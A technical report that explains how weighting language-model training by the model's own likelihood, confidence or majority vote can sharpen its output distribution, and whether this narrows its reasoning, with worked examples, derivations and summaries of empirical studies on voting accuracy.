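# Training a language model by its own likelihood, and whether this narrows its reasoning and judgment

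## What it means for a model's own likelihood to weight its training

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then train it further on narrower aims, such as solving mathematics problems or following instructions. Some methods for this second stage give an output, or a single token within it, more influence on the next update if the model already gave it a high probability. This report calls any such rule self-likelihood weighting.

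Weighting training by the model's own likelihood is appealing mostly because it saves money. It uses probabilities the model already produces with every output, instead of answer keys and human graders, which cost money and may not exist for hard problems. However, a rule that favors probable text may train away correct but unusual reasoning, because the model tends to give a low probability to steps that few texts contain. Similarly, evaluators (or judges), which are models that score, compare or verify outputs, might give familiar text a higher score than better text.

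### Tokens, paths and answers

Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A reasoning path is one complete written solution, and its path likelihood is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

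One small factor makes a product much smaller. Real solutions have hundreds or thousands of tokens, but four are enough to show this.

| Path | Token probabilities | Product | Per-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but wrong | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.518 | 0.85 |
| Correct, with one unusual step | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.50 |
| The same correct path plus four filler tokens | as above, then 0.99 four times | 0.062 | 0.71 |

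The correct path is eight times less likely than the wrong one, and its last token accounts for the whole difference.

Mi and Huang (2026), in *Sampling via Decision-Flow*, give a case that looks similar. To solve x² = 5x, one should move everything to one side and factor, which yields x = 0 and x = 5. A model may instead divide both sides by x, which assumes that x is not zero and loses the solution x = 0. They say the division path is more probable because it matches common patterns and takes fewer steps. The equation is only an illustration and doesn't show how often the likelier path is wrong.

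Path likelihoods shrink quickly with length, so researchers often report the average log-probability per token instead. The last column of the table converts that average back into a probability. Averaging narrows the gap between the two paths from a factor of 8 to a factor of about 1.7. If each path had 200 tokens and they differed at only one, the averages would differ by about one percent. Averaging can also raise a path's score without improving the solution. In the third row, four predictable tokens that add no content lift the correct path's average from 0.50 to 0.71. When He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used such quantities as rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, the raw product of token probabilities drove a small model toward overly brief answers, and the per-token averages drove it toward repetition.

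The choice between summed and length-averaged log-probability matters even without training. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) sampled many programs per problem and chose one to submit. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability beat picking at random, while picking by the summed log-probability could do slightly worse than random. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) answered grade-school word problems by taking a vote among sampled solutions. Accuracy was 59.9% when each solution's vote was weighted by the product of its token probabilities, 74.1% when it was weighted by the length-averaged probability, and 74.4% when all votes counted equally. The last two figures are close because the length-averaged probabilities on that model were similar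 to one another, so weighting by them was nearly the same as counting votes equally.

Voting depends on the answer probability, which is the total probability of all paths that end in a given answer. Answer probability and path likelihood can favor different answers. Suppose a wrong answer has a single path with probability 0.30, while the right answer has five paths with probability 0.10 each. The right answer is more likely overall, at 0.50, even though the most likely single path leads to the wrong one.

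Entropy, by contrast, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is minus the sum of p log p over the options, and it is zero when one option has all the probability. The two paths in the table could share their first three tokens and differ only from the fourth, where the model gives 0.8 to one continuation and 0.1 to the other. The entropy at the fourth token is the same for both paths, because it doesn't depend on which token the program draws. Rewarding low entropy is therefore slightly different from rewarding likely paths, although the two often go together.

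### How training changes the probabilities

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example solutions and adjusts the model to make each of their tokens more probable. The usual loss for a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 0.1 contributes 2.3 and one with probability 0.9 contributes 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore influenced most by the tokens the model rated least likely. Weighting the loss by the model's own likelihood weakens or reverses that tendency.

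Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. The model writes several, each receives a reward, and the update makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a version in which a checking program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

Many such methods add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a policy trained against an imperfect reward can drift into nonsensical text that scores well, and that penalizing divergence from a copy of the initial model, called the reference model, limits this. The training objective becomes the average reward minus β times the divergence. The best policy under this objective, a known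 result that He and colleagues use, multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

A small β lets the reward dominate, and a large one keeps the policy close to the reference model. Suppose the correct path in the table earns a reward of 1 and the wrong path earns 0. With β = 1, the correct path's likelihood relative to the wrong one rises by a factor of 2.7, but it is still the less likely of the two. With β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4, which makes the two almost equally likely. So when the penalty is on, even an accurate reward leaves some of the reference model's preferences in place. The penalty is optional, as Yue and colleagues note.

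Researchers use pass@k to measure what a model can still reach. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that k of the n, chosen at random, include a correct one. That chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A problem whose only correct path has probability 0.065 counts as solved 6.5% of the time at k = 1 and about 49% at k = 10. Pass@k at large k therefore measures coverage, meaning how many problems the model still solves with non-negligible probability. In mathematics, though, a sample can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues took a base model (one without the reinforcement learning) and checked by hand its samples for the hardest grade-school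 problems it had solved at all. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems.

### Where the weight can enter

The most direct method is to change the loss on given example solutions. The developer multiplies each token's term by something that grows with the model's probability for that token, instead of counting every token equally, so the surprising token in the correct path above would count for less. A coarser version selects whole examples. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) compared training on high-likelihood and low-likelihood solutions. Models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters did better with the likely ones, while models of 7 and 8 billion did better on most tasks with the unlikely ones, given five passes through the data. In all these designs, the solutions come from a source other than the model being trained, so an unusual step at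 least appears in the training set.

A second possibility is to reward whole outputs sampled from the model. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) weights each sampled response by the model's own probability for it, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards low entropy averaged over the response. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) samples several responses per prompt and trains the model on the most likely one. The paper calls the general process sharpening, a shift of probability toward responses that already score well by the model's own measure.

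Sampling itself gives likely paths more weight in training, whatever the reward is. A path with probability 0.065 has about a 66% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples, while one with probability 0.001 has less than a 2% chance. A path that is never sampled receives no reward, however good it is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about problems where no sample is correct, so reinforcement learning has no successful solution to reinforce.

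A model's likelihood can also weight its training through agreement among samples. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, the method Li and colleagues start from, typically samples 64 solutions to a problem and treats the most common final answer as correct. This majority-vote reward depends on the probability of the final answer, regardless of how likely each path to it is. Li and colleagues use this method to argue for their own. They reason that voting selects the peak of the distribution, and that the chance of two independent samples matching is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is largest when one output has all the probability. They conclude that one may as well reward probability directly.

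The argument gives too little attention to the difference between answers and paths. In the example with one wrong path at 0.30 and five right ones at 0.10 each, a majority vote over enough samples rewards the right answer and all five of its paths. A reward equal to path probability instead gives the wrong path three times as much as any right one, which would push the model toward the wrong answer.

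Finally, likelihood can affect training through a judge, even when no probability appears in the formula. If a judge gives higher scores to familiar, predictable text than to other text of equal quality (a typicality bias), a policy trained on its scores learns to write more familiar, predictable text. Huang and colleagues list the model's judgment of its own output as a possible self-reward, alongside likelihood and confidence. When the judge is a separate model, the relevant probabilities are the judge's, which may not resemble the policy's.

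### The question, stated precisely

Discussions of this subject easily confuse typicality, fluency, correctness and confidence. Typical text resembles most of the text on its subject. Fluent text reads smoothly, and even an unusual proof can be fluent. Whether an answer is correct depends only on the problem. Confidence, in this literature, describes the probabilities a model assigns, not its tone. A model can be confident in an answer even when every path to it is unlikely. For example, if a thousand different paths each have probability 0.0009 and all end in the same number, the model gives that number a probability of at least 0.9.

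None of the first three guarantees the last, but they may well accompany it. Huang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect solutions that a small model, Phi3.5-Mini, wrote for competition mathematics problems, and found that the correct ones were noticeably more likely. This seems to conflict with Mi and Huang's claim that generation probability and reasoning quality are systematically mismatched. Both can be true, because correct solutions can be more likely overall even if the likely path is wrong on many individual problems.

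The question is whether self-likelihood weighting lowers the probability of correct paths that were already unlikely under the model. Average accuracy can rise whether or not this happens. In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, the likely path is correct on 70, and training raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.95. On the other 30, the only correct path is an unlikely one, and training lowers its probability from 0.1 to 0.01. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 45% to 67%, but pass@50 falls from nearly 100% to about 82%.

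This is why the comparison between small and large k matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* interprets a gain at k = 1 with no gain at large k as a sign that training has mainly moved probability among solutions the model could already produce. Even pass@k can miss a loss, because a model that had five ways to solve a problem and keeps only one still passes. A claim of narrowing also needs a stated baseline. In the strict sense, narrowing means that an unlikely correct path falls below its starting probability, which excludes a path that rises but by less than it would have under equal weights.

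### Entropy minimization and pseudo-labels

The idea comes from earlier work on semi-supervised learning, where a classifier has a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio trained a classifier to fit the labels it had and to make confident (low-entropy) predictions on the unlabeled examples. An adjustable weight λ set how much the second goal counted. They stated that unlabeled data help only under an assumption, in their case that the classes are well separated. If few examples lie near the boundary, a confident prediction is probably right. Self-training, in which a classifier labels the examples it is confident about and then learns from those labels, is the special case λ = 1.

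On artificial data with two classes, their method had an average error of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the same classifier trained on the labeled examples alone and 10.4% when every label was known. The gain was largest where the classes overlapped least. Grandvalet and Bengio also built a case that broke the assumption, with the true boundary running through the middle of each cluster. Their method did no harm there, because tuning on the labeled examples set λ close to zero, which effectively removed the entropy term. A language model trained only on its own confidence has no labeled examples for tuning such a weight.

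Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, simplified the method further by treating the class with the highest predicted probability as the true label for each unlabeled image, and choosing that class again at every update. Lee showed that this amounts to minimizing entropy and relied on the same assumption about separated classes. With 600 labeled images of handwritten digits, the method reduced the error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee increased the weight on the pseudo-labels slowly from zero, because too high a weight disturbed learning even on the labeled images.

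The obvious failure is that the model trains on its own confident mistakes. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) that naive pseudo-labeling overfits to its own wrong labels. One of their remedies was to keep a minimum number of examples with true labels in every batch.

He and colleagues trace the confidence rewards now used for language models back to this work, and those rewards inherited its assumption along with its method. A picture of a seven has one right label, so a classifier loses nothing by putting all its probability on that label. But a mathematics problem may have one right answer and many right solutions, and a language model can shift its probability toward one solution and lose the others.

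## What the mathematics predicts when likelihood sets the weight

Which solution a model keeps, and how quickly it loses the others, depends on the rule that sets the weights. This is easiest to see if we leave out the neural network and treat the model as a short list of paths whose probabilities can take any values that sum to one.

### Six paths and two answers

Suppose a problem has one wrong path with probability 0.40 and five correct paths with probability 0.12 each. The model answers correctly 60% of the time, even though its most likely path is wrong. Weighting each path by its own probability means squaring the probabilities and then rescaling them to sum to one. The wrong path gets 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, and the five correct ones together get 5 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.072. After rescaling, the wrong path has probability 0.16/0.232, or about 0.69. A second round, with the new probabilities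 as weights, raises it to about 0.96, which reduces accuracy to about 4%.

The shift is fast because each round squares the ratios between path probabilities. The wrong path starts out 3.3 times as likely as any one correct path, and that ratio rises to 11 after the first round and 123 after the second. Raising every probability to a power α and rescaling gives a power distribution, in which every ratio is also raised to the power α. The two rounds correspond to α = 2 and α = 4. If the second round had reused the original probabilities as weights, the result would be α = 3, and the wrong path would have a probability of 0.88. Fairly mild sharpening is enough to put the wrong answer ahead in this example, since it overtakes the right one once α passes about 1.34.

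A majority vote over answers favors the correct answer from the start, by 0.60 to 0.40.

The result also depends on where the paths separate. Suppose all five correct paths begin with the same token, which has probability 0.60, and then split evenly, while the wrong path begins with a different token and has only one possible continuation. Squaring the probabilities one token at a time gives the correct first token 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, whereas squaring whole paths gave 0.69 to the wrong answer. The two methods are easy to confuse because sampling at a lower "temperature" uses the token-by-token version. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves that, in general, sharpening whole paths shifts more probability toward tokens with few likely continuations than token-by-token sharpening does. This puts a correct idea at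 a disadvantage just because it can be written in many ways.

### The exponent under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning reaches the same power distributions by a different route. Let π(y) be the reference model's probability for path y, and let the reward be log π(y). With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy before rescaling is then

π(y) × exp(log π(y)/β) = π(y) × π(y)^(1/β) = π(y)^(1 + 1/β).

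Tomihari and Sato derive the exponent α = 1 + 1/β, as do Huang and colleagues. When β = 1, the exponent is 2, so one complete optimization has exactly the same effect as one round of self-weighting. When β = 10, the exponent is 1.1, and the wrong path's probability rises only from 0.40 to 0.43. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the single most likely path. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compares that extreme to beam search, a decoding method that looks for highly probable text.

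Averaging the log-probability over tokens greatly weakens the sharpening. He and colleagues' formula for this reward implies an exponent of 1 + 1/(βL) for a path of L tokens after the first optimization. With β = 1 and L = 200, the exponent is 1.005. The same β can therefore produce strong sharpening under one reward and almost none under another. Paths of different lengths also get different exponents, so the result is no longer a true power distribution.

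### When the reward follows the policy

In the derivation above, the reward stays fixed while the policy changes. The confidence rewards that He and colleagues catalogue instead use the current policy's probabilities. Write q for the current policy, so that the reward is log q(y). The average of log q(y) over the policy's own outputs is minus its entropy, H(q). The average reward minus the penalty is then

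−H(q) − β × [−H(q) − average of log π(y)] = (β − 1) × H(q) + β × average of log π(y).

For β above 1, the first term favors a spread-out policy and the second favors likely paths. Dividing the objective by β − 1 leaves the entropy plus β/(β − 1) times the average of log π(y), without changing which policy is best. The best policy is proportional to π(y)^(β/(β − 1)). With β = 2 the exponent is 2, compared with 1.5 for the fixed reward. With β = 1.1 it is 11, compared with about 1.9.

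At β = 1 the entropy term vanishes, so the best policy puts all its probability on the most likely path. Below 1 the entropy term is negative, and any spread of probability across paths lowers the total. The best policy is still to put all the probability on the most likely path, but putting it all on any other path is a local optimum, where small changes only make the total worse. Noisy training could therefore settle on a different path.

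A round-by-round calculation gives the same result. If the policy's exponent is a, the next round of optimization changes it to 1 + a/β. Starting from 1 with β = 2, the exponents are 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. With β = 1 they are 2, 3, 4 and so on, growing without limit. Under the length-averaged reward, the threshold for unlimited growth falls from β = 1 to β = 1/L, where L is the path length in tokens. For paths of 200 tokens, that is 0.005.

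Training can also reset the reference model to the current policy after each round. The table compares the combinations on the six-path example, with each round trained to its exact optimum.

| Recomputed each round | Exponent after k rounds | Wrong path after 3 rounds, β = 2 | Wrong path in the limit, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 1/β | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Reward only | approaches β/(β − 1) for β above 1 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
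| Reference only | 1 + k/β | 0.80 | 1 |
| Reward and reference | (1 + 1/β)^k | 0.92 | 1 |

A KL penalty limits the total shift only if the reference stays fixed. If the reference moves, a larger β slows the collapse but does not prevent it.

### A reward for the majority answer

He et al. prove their main theorem for a reward of 1 for matching the majority vote and 0 otherwise, with a new vote in each round and the KL penalty measured from the current policy. Under these conditions, exact optimization in each round multiplies the probability of every path to the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others unchanged, and rescales them all to sum to 1. In the six-path example with β = 1, the correct answer's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 over three rounds.

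He and colleagues' theorem applies when the majority answer stays the same throughout training and its total probability rises at every update. They conclude that this probability converges to 1 geometrically, with the shortfall multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, and that the policy converges to the reference model restricted to the initial majority answer. In the limit, the probability of each path to that answer is its reference probability divided by the answer's total reference probability, and every other path has probability zero.

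This limit preserves unusual reasoning better than the power distributions do. In the example, each correct path rises from 0.12 to 0.20, and a correct path with a probability of only 0.001 would rise by the same factor, 1/0.60. But the limit removes every path to any other answer, so if the majority answer is wrong, all correct paths disappear, however likely they were. If the labels in the example were swapped, so that the single path at 0.40 was correct and the other five were wrong, majority-vote training would remove the correct path even though it is the model's most likely one. The limit therefore narrows the model's reasoning, in the strict sense, only on problems where the initial majority is wrong.

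*SIMIT* (2026), which adapts vision-language models during use, shows that when the majority answer is wrong, even the first exact update lowers the probability of the correct answer. Voting without training has a similar property. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that extra votes reduce errors exponentially when the correct answer is the most common. When a wrong answer is the most common, extra votes make failure more certain.

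The limit depends on the moving reference. With a fixed reference and a fixed β, *SIMIT* shows that repeating the exact optimization returns the same distribution after the first update. In the six-path example with β = 1, the correct answer would stay at 0.80. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) likewise proves that, for any reward of 0 or 1, the optimal policy approaches the reference restricted to rewarded outputs only as β approaches zero. Raising the share of rewarded outputs to 90% takes a β of about 0.23 if they began at 10% and 0.45 if they began at 50%. With no penalty, a policy that keeps every rewarded path scores the same as one that keeps only one of them.

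### Whether the stated rate follows

The theorem's second assumption is too weak to support its conclusion. Suppose the majority answer's probability goes 0.60, 0.65, 0.675 and so on, with each increase half the one before. It rises at every update but never passes 0.70. He and colleagues also argue that a real update lands somewhere between the current policy and the exact optimum. That limits how fast the probability can rise but sets no minimum rate.

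The paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the exact optimum. The probability then converges to 1 geometrically, at a rate that depends on η. When the probability is near 1, each update that covers exactly that fraction multiplies its shortfall from 1 by 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). The theorem gives the rate for the best case, in which every update reaches the optimum. With β = 1, the factor is 0.37 in that case and 0.94 if each update covers a tenth of the distance. Reducing the shortfall tenfold takes a little over two rounds in the first case and about 35 in the second.

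The appendix also makes a smaller error. It treats the factor that multiplies the shortfall in late rounds as an upper limit for every round, but earlier rounds can be slower. In the six-path example with β = 1 and complete updates, the shortfall goes from 0.40 to 0.197, 0.083 and 0.032, which gives factors of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.39. A valid limit has to depend on p, the majority answer's starting probability. For complete updates, the limit is 1/(1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)p), which is 0.85 when β = 1 and p is 10%. With this limit, the proof of geometric convergence holds, but the guaranteed rate is slower.

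Ordinary gradient steps may not satisfy even the stronger assumption. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) analyzed a policy with one adjustable score per option, exact gradients and no penalty. They proved that the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and proved a matching lower bound. Suppose the options are final answers and only the majority answer, which has probability p, earns a reward. The gradient on its score contains the factor p(1 − p), and converting a change in score to a change in probability brings in the same factor again. Near certainty, each step therefore reduces the shortfall by an amount proportional to its square, so the fraction removed per step shrinks toward zero. This process meets both assumptions of the theorem as stated, but the shortfall doesn't shrink geometrically.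 If it is 1% after 1,000 steps, reaching 0.1% takes roughly 10,000 steps in total.

The rate still falls toward zero near certainty when the votes are sampled. For two possible answers and three votes, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) gives the average push on the score as p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

He and colleagues did see a nearly geometric decline on the problems they tracked (on one, the shortfall fell from 20% at step 20 to 1% at step 50), so their rate may hold roughly in practice for reasons outside the proof. The observed decline is hard to compare with the theorem's rate because their default training had no KL penalty (β = 0), and in that case the theorem, taken literally, would predict certainty after one round.

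The proof tracks only the total probability of the majority answer, not how that total is divided among the reasoning paths that lead to it, and this gap matters more for unusual reasoning. Exact optimization preserves the paths' relative proportions. But in the setting of Mei and colleagues, a gradient step raises each rewarded path's score in proportion to its current probability, so likely paths to the majority answer gain on rare ones. The theorem's assumptions establish which way the total moves, but not how fast it moves or whether rare paths survive.

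### Sharpening and the coverage condition

Huang and colleagues study, more generally, how many samples from the original model a training method needs before the new model reliably produces the response that was most likely under the original. They call a model sharpened if it assigns at least 1 − δ of its probability to that response on all but a fraction ε of prompts.

The number of samples needed depends on what Huang and colleagues call the coverage coefficient, which is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the most likely response. For the six-path problem it is 1/0.40, or 2.5, so a handful of samples will almost certainly include that response. For a solution of 200 tokens with probability 0.9 each, it is about 1.4 billion, which makes sampling impractical. They prove that, in the worst case, any method limited to drawing samples and reading their likelihoods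 needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the coefficient. Fine-tuning on the most likely of many samples comes close to this limit. They also give a looser version that counts nearly optimal responses, which makes the condition much easier to meet.

The reinforcement learning version draws only two responses per prompt, but it requires the most likely response to be clearly more likely than every other. If two responses are almost equally likely, the reward hardly distinguishes them. A variant that deliberately explores can avoid the coverage condition when the set of possible models has enough structure.

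Coverage in this sense concerns only the model's most likely response, whether or not it is correct, so it differs from the coverage that pass@k measures. A model can have an excellent coefficient on a problem where its chance of a correct answer is close to zero.

A model can't gain information from its own outputs, but Huang and colleagues argue that this process can still help computationally. Scoring a given path takes little computation, but finding the path with the highest score is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every model. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, can easily miss that path. In the version of the six-path example where the correct paths share a first token, greedy decoding takes that token (0.60 against 0.40) and ends on a path with probability 0.12, missing the one with probability 0.40. Sampling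 several complete paths and comparing their scores can find it, and training on the result stores it for later. Once the most likely path has a probability above one half, greedy decoding is certain to return it.

In this example the search finds a wrong answer, so training makes the model worse. If the right and wrong labels were swapped, the same search would find a correct solution that greedy decoding misses, and training would make it the model's standard answer. The original model could already produce that solution, so training would only reduce the computation needed to reach it.

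*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that more sharpening helps on a single problem exactly when correct paths have a higher average log-probability than wrong paths. Both averages weight the paths by their sharpened probabilities. As the exponent α increases, accuracy P changes at a rate equal to P(1 − P) multiplied by the gap between the averages (correct minus wrong). In the six-path example at α = 1, P(1 − P) is 0.24 and the gap is log 0.12 − log 0.40 = −1.20, so the rate is −0.29. Raising α by 0.1 should therefore lower accuracy by about 2.9 percentage points, and direct calculation gives a fall from 60% to 57.1%.

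The gap can also change sign as α increases. Suppose a problem has two correct paths at 0.20 each, one wrong path at 0.30 and thirty more wrong paths at 0.01 each. Correct paths are likelier on average, so mild sharpening raises accuracy from 40% to 48% at α = 1.5, mainly by reducing the weight of the thirty unlikely paths. At higher exponents, the single most likely path gets most of the weight. That path is wrong, so accuracy falls to 28% at α = 4 and continues toward zero. Accuracy can therefore rise and then collapse because of the initial distribution alone, without any fault in the training.

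The best exponent seems to vary a lot between real problems. Xiao and colleagues sampled from sharpened versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 20 competition problems. One problem needed α = 16 for its best accuracy, while another reached perfect accuracy at α = 2. The best single exponent for the whole set was 2, but accuracy at that setting averaged 13 percentage points below the accuracy at each problem's own best exponent. Taking the best of five noisy accuracies for each problem exaggerates this shortfall somewhat, but the formula predicts such variation if the gap is positive on some problems and negative on others.

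### What the models leave out

Real training uses a finite number of samples, so the assumption of a stable majority can fail. In the six-path example, a vote among 8 samples picks the wrong answer about 29% of the time if ties break at random, and a vote among 64 samples does so about 5% of the time. If the first vote picks the wrong answer and the update is complete (β = 1), that answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64, and later votes will mostly confirm it. Smaller updates give later votes more chance to correct the error.

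He and colleagues checked stability with 1,024 samples per problem, instead of their default 8, and saw no change of majority in 200 iterations. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed for a vote grows as one over the square of the gap between the two leading answers, so a gap of 0.02 needs a hundred times as many samples as a gap of 0.20. For two answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the chance that m votes miss the true majority by exp(−2m(p − ½)²), where p is the probability of the correct answer. With 1,024 votes, the bound is about one in a billion at p = 0.60 but 81% at p = 0.51, which guarantees almost nothing. A single update is also most likely to change which answer leads when the answers are nearly tied. *The Race Is Decided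 Early!* (2026) models majority-vote training as a race between the leading answers, in which sampling noise feeds back into the reward.

Finite samples also weaken the prediction that rare paths to the majority answer survive. In most updates a rare path isn't sampled, so it becomes more likely only if the changes that favor the sampled paths also favor it.

Whether they do depends on the network's shared parameters, which prevent it from adjusting each path separately. The list of independent probabilities leaves this out. Dymetman demonstrates the effect with a tiny model that writes three symbols from a vocabulary of three and earns a reward if the first matches the last. Nine of the 27 sequences qualify, but the model has access only to the second symbol when it chooses the third, so it can't reproduce the reference restricted to those nine. With β = 0.2, optimization put 97% of the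 probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout. The other six valid sequences should together have had about half. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on one repeated-symbol sequence. Large language models are far more flexible than this, so the example establishes only that such a collapse can happen when every valid output earns the same reward.

The formulas also don't guarantee that training will reach the best policy they describe. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* tested 3-billion-parameter models and found that sampling from a sharpened distribution could compete with reinforcement learning on task rewards, but that using reinforcement learning to train toward the sharpened distribution was highly unstable.

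Finally, all of these derivations treat one problem at a time, but an update on one problem also changes the model's probabilities on others. An update that reinforces a mistake on one problem may still make a correct path more likely on another. The effect on other problems may also be harmful. Training sometimes pushes the model toward the same answer on many unrelated problems, which, as Ding points out, single-problem theory can't explain.

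## How often the likely answer is the correct one

Whether sharpening helps on a problem depends on whether the model's correct paths are more likely than its wrong ones. Researchers can't derive mathematically how often this is true, so they have measured it on models that are no longer being trained. Some sample many solutions to a problem and check whether the most common final answer is correct, which tests answer probability. Others check whether a model gives its correct solutions higher token probabilities than its wrong ones, which is closer to testing path likelihood.

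### Correct answers that lose the vote

Majority voting usually helps on competition mathematics. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tested two small models on four contests of 30 problems each, sampling solutions in groups of eight. They also ran one of the models without its usual long reasoning stage, which made twelve combinations of model setup and contest. The vote beat a single sample in all twelve, even where a single sample was right only 3% of the time. The table shows two of the contests.

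| Model and contest | One sample right | Vote of eight right | At least one of eight right | Correct answer outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 74.2% | 81.6% | 85.6% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 46.0% | 56.4% | 65.5% | 14% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 76.5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 44.3% | 40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, AIME 2024 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 32.8% | 45% |
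| Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, HMMT 2025 | 3.4% | 7.3% | 14.1% | 48% |

The last column shows how often a wrong answer won in groups that contained a correct one. It follows from the two columns before it and is approximate because the paper's estimates for those columns use different groupings of the samples. A correct answer rarely loses when the model is accurate, but it loses in nearly half of these groups when the problems are hard for the model. Where it loses, a majority-vote reward would train the model against its own correct solutions.

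Zhao and colleagues also sampled the 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 other mathematics problems. They report 2.7 groups of answers with a correct majority for every group with an incorrect one, so the majority was wrong about 27% of the time. However, the size of the training set they built from these groups implies that the majority was wrong more often, about 40% of the time or more.

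They trained a model on that set to read all eight solutions and write a final answer. It beat the vote in all twelve combinations, by the widest margin when the leading answer had few votes. So a reader can sometimes recognize a correct minority solution from its content, although the trained model also sometimes wrote a solution that was not among the eight.

In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) drew 64 solutions per problem from two base models on a large collection of mathematics problems. The most common answer was right more often when more solutions agreed on it, and its accuracy dropped sharply when few did. At least one of the 64 solutions was correct much more often than the most common answer was. Yu and colleagues cited this gap as the reason for a training method that gives minority answers some weight. The gap somewhat overstates what is lost by keeping only the most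 common answer, because one correct answer in 64 attempts can be luck.

Correct answers also lose the vote in stronger models. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 150 recent contest questions. With 16 solutions per question, the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. So when the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

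Ma and Zhang then tried to correct the wrong votes. They collected eight more attempts and replaced the vote only if at least a set number of them agreed on a different answer. A replacement that turns a wrong answer into a right one is a rescue, and the reverse is a regression.

When the eight attempts were more reasoning by the same model, requiring five to agree raised accuracy by only 0.74 percentage points, and no answers were replaced when seven or eight had to agree. Of the questions the original vote got wrong, at least five new attempts repeated the wrong answer on 31%, and no answer appeared five times on about 65%.

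Having the same model write programs and then running them worked better. Requiring five to agree produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases, and requiring six produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions. Attempts by a more accurate second model produced 9.04 rescues per 100 cases at the threshold of five, but combining the two models never clearly beat using the second model alone. With a less accurate second model, regressions outnumbered rescues at thresholds of five and six.

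These results suggest that sampling more reasoning from the same model mostly repeats its errors, while running code can expose some of them. The program results rest on few questions, though. When all eight programs had to agree, they changed the vote on only eight distinct questions.

### Hard multiple-choice questions

Voting did much worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew at least 64 answers per question from each of two older small models. Voting over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

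Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This can happen because voting almost always picks the most likely option. If the correct option has probability 0.20 and a wrong one has 0.50, the vote is almost always wrong, which lowers accuracy on that question by about 20 points. If the correct option has probability 0.40 and the other three have 0.20 each, the vote is almost always right, which raises accuracy by about 60 points. Three questions of the first kind and one of the second would leave the average roughly unchanged, even though voting lowered accuracy on three of the four.

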